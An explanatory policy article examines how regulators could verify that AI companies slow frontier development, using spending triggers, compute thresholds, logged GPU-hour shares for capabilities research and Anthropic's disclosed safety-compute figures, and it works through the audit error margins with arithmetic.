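A company could be required to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to improve capability substantially, including a decision to try a new form of training. This would come close to requiring notice of a planned run, and it could alert a regulator to an unusually efficient run that no compute threshold would catch. But the company would have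 to judge which decisions were likely to bring substantial gains, and developers often find that hard to predict.

#### Objections to a spending trigger

A company might divide its research among several legal entities, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other fields. Banking law, for example, treats companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also estimate that only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice. Their answer is convincing for well-known companies, but less so for a new one with complicated foreign ownership.

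They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier. They say the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so dangerous abilities could quickly reach companies that the rules don't cover. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, $1 billion pays for about 14 runs of 10^26 FLOP. The company with 20 smaller runs would spend only about $126 million on chips for them, and would fall outside the law unless its other research costs were very large.

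A lower figure would cover more companies, and lawmakers could also combine spending with compute. Anthropic's policy framework combines a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a test of revenue or research spending. Requiring both conditions exempts small companies, but it also exempts developers whose efficient models fall below the compute threshold. Requiring only one of the two would miss fewer developers but impose duties on more companies.

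Spending is also hard to measure. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for research for five years. A regulator could count the full price in the first year or spread it out at $600 million a year, which on its own is below the trigger. The sample text does not specify which method to use. If the chips also serve customers, someone has to decide how much of their cost counts as research, which requires company records of how the chips were used.

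### Logging every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen on 17 November 2026, describes how a company could keep such records. Dean and Larsen, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, want a way to verify that companies have slowed the development of more capable AI. A company that agreed to slow down would keep its chips but use more of them to serve customers and fewer for research that makes models more capable.

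Each company would keep a database of every job on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). For a research job, the entry would list the job's owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. It would also link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to any agent that started the job, since agents can now launch experiments themselves. For customer use, the company would record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results fed back into training.

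The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Research counts as "capabilities" work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes running experiments on algorithms, preparing data and training stronger models. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline.

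Their example compares an ordinary period with a slowdown. Capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, such as safety research, misuse monitoring and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The 66% includes 2% that went to serving customers but also produced material for training.

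The company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with its method, the likely error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. They would then move them to financial filings or a new regulation with stronger penalties for false figures, because SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

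#### What a 20% share allows

A company that cut its research this far could still train very large models. Take one with 500,000 H100s, about as many chips as OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Over two weeks it has:

500,000 × 336 = 1.68 × 10^8 chip-hours

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The 20% share comes to about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP every two weeks, while a 66% share would come to 1.6 × 10^26. If the company used the whole 20% share for one training run, it would pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

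Cutting research from 66% to 20% of the company's compute is a 3.3-fold reduction. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling sixfold a year, better methods would make up for the cut in about eight months. It would probably take longer, because researchers also need compute to find better methods. The company could also undo the cut by acquiring more chips, since 20% of a fleet 3.3 times as large is as much compute as 66% of the original. A limit on research's share would therefore have to be combined with a limit on total compute, or be lowered regularly.

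#### The size of the error

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure to show low research figures would have strong reasons to find weaknesses in it. They estimate that more demanding audits could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has yet tried such a system at full scale.

An error of that size would hardly obscure a fall from 66% to 20%. But if the error is 6% of all the company's compute, it amounts to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP every two weeks in the example, more than enough for a training run at the EU's threshold. The audits could show that a company had broadly changed its priorities, but they could not rule out a single forbidden run.

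AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that during a temporary pause, governments could require companies to use all their compute for inference, meaning running existing models. This simpler rule might be easier to check because auditors would have far fewer borderline research projects to classify. But it would also stop safety research that needs new training runs, unless the rule made an exception for it.

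### Anthropic's figures for a week in July

Anthropic made a first disclosure of this kind on 17 September 2026, two months before Dean and Larsen's proposal. Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic said it measures compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

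In the week Anthropic sampled, 13–20 July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Infobae explains that this work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work's share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

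Dean and Larsen's definition is stricter, and under it some of Anthropic's 6% safety share might count as capabilities work. Another company could publish a higher share by defining safety work more broadly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method. It also notes that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

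Outsiders can check some of the context. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of the total compute that Anthropic and four other leading developers use. The estimates include rented chips, which matters because some developers rent most of their capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). But they combine compute for research, training and serving customers, so outsiders can't use them to confirm how Anthropic divides its research compute. Outsiders also can't work out from the 6% how large the research effort was or which models it was meant to produce.

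An outsider would need the company's records to verify the share itself. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists two requirements: publishing the category definitions with the figures, and rerunning the classifier on a random sample of jobs. The sample would have to come from the full list of jobs, because a reviewer who saw only the jobs the company selected could not tell what was missing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan for evaluators embedded at the company to monitor these measurements, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

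A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses six units of compute and other research uses 94, including 40 for one large training run. If the company had taken its sample a week after that run ended, when the freed chips were idle or serving customers and nothing else had changed, the safety share would have been 10% instead of 6%. Regular reports would show such swings and be much better evidence of a change in priorities.

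### Using run notices and company records together

A regulator who is notified of a planned training run can prepare for a particular model. Records of a company's total compute use include work that thresholds on single runs miss, but a regulator can't tell from them what that work will produce.

| Situation | Notice of a run above a threshold | Company-wide record |
|---|---|---|
| One large planned run | Identifies the model and its expected dates | Shows more research compute once the run starts |
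| Many runs below the threshold | None | Shows their combined compute |
| Continuous training of one model | Depends on the developer updating its projection | Shows the compute in every period |
| Efficient model from a large company | None if the run is small enough | Shows the company's effort, but not the model's ability |
| Efficient model from a small company | None if the run is small enough | None if the company falls outside the law |

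The records also give later warning than a spending trigger, which can apply a year before training. A report on the last two weeks covers only compute the company has already used. The regulator could still see the increase from a three-month run long before the model is finished, but a run of a few days could be over before the next report. To give warning before training starts, companies would also have to forecast their compute use.

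Publishing forecasts, or even detailed records every two weeks, would raise the same secrecy problem as publishing notices of planned runs. A regulator could receive the detailed figures in confidence and publish less precise ones later. The public would then depend on the regulator and auditors to notice anything suspicious, but companies would have less reason to resist the system.

A regulator with both kinds of information could also check one against the other. In the example with 500,000 chips, a 66% share comes to about 111 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the company had declared one run on 200,000 chips, that run would account for about 67 million of them. The remaining 44 million would be enough for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator could ask whether the company used them for experiments and data preparation or for another large, undeclared run.
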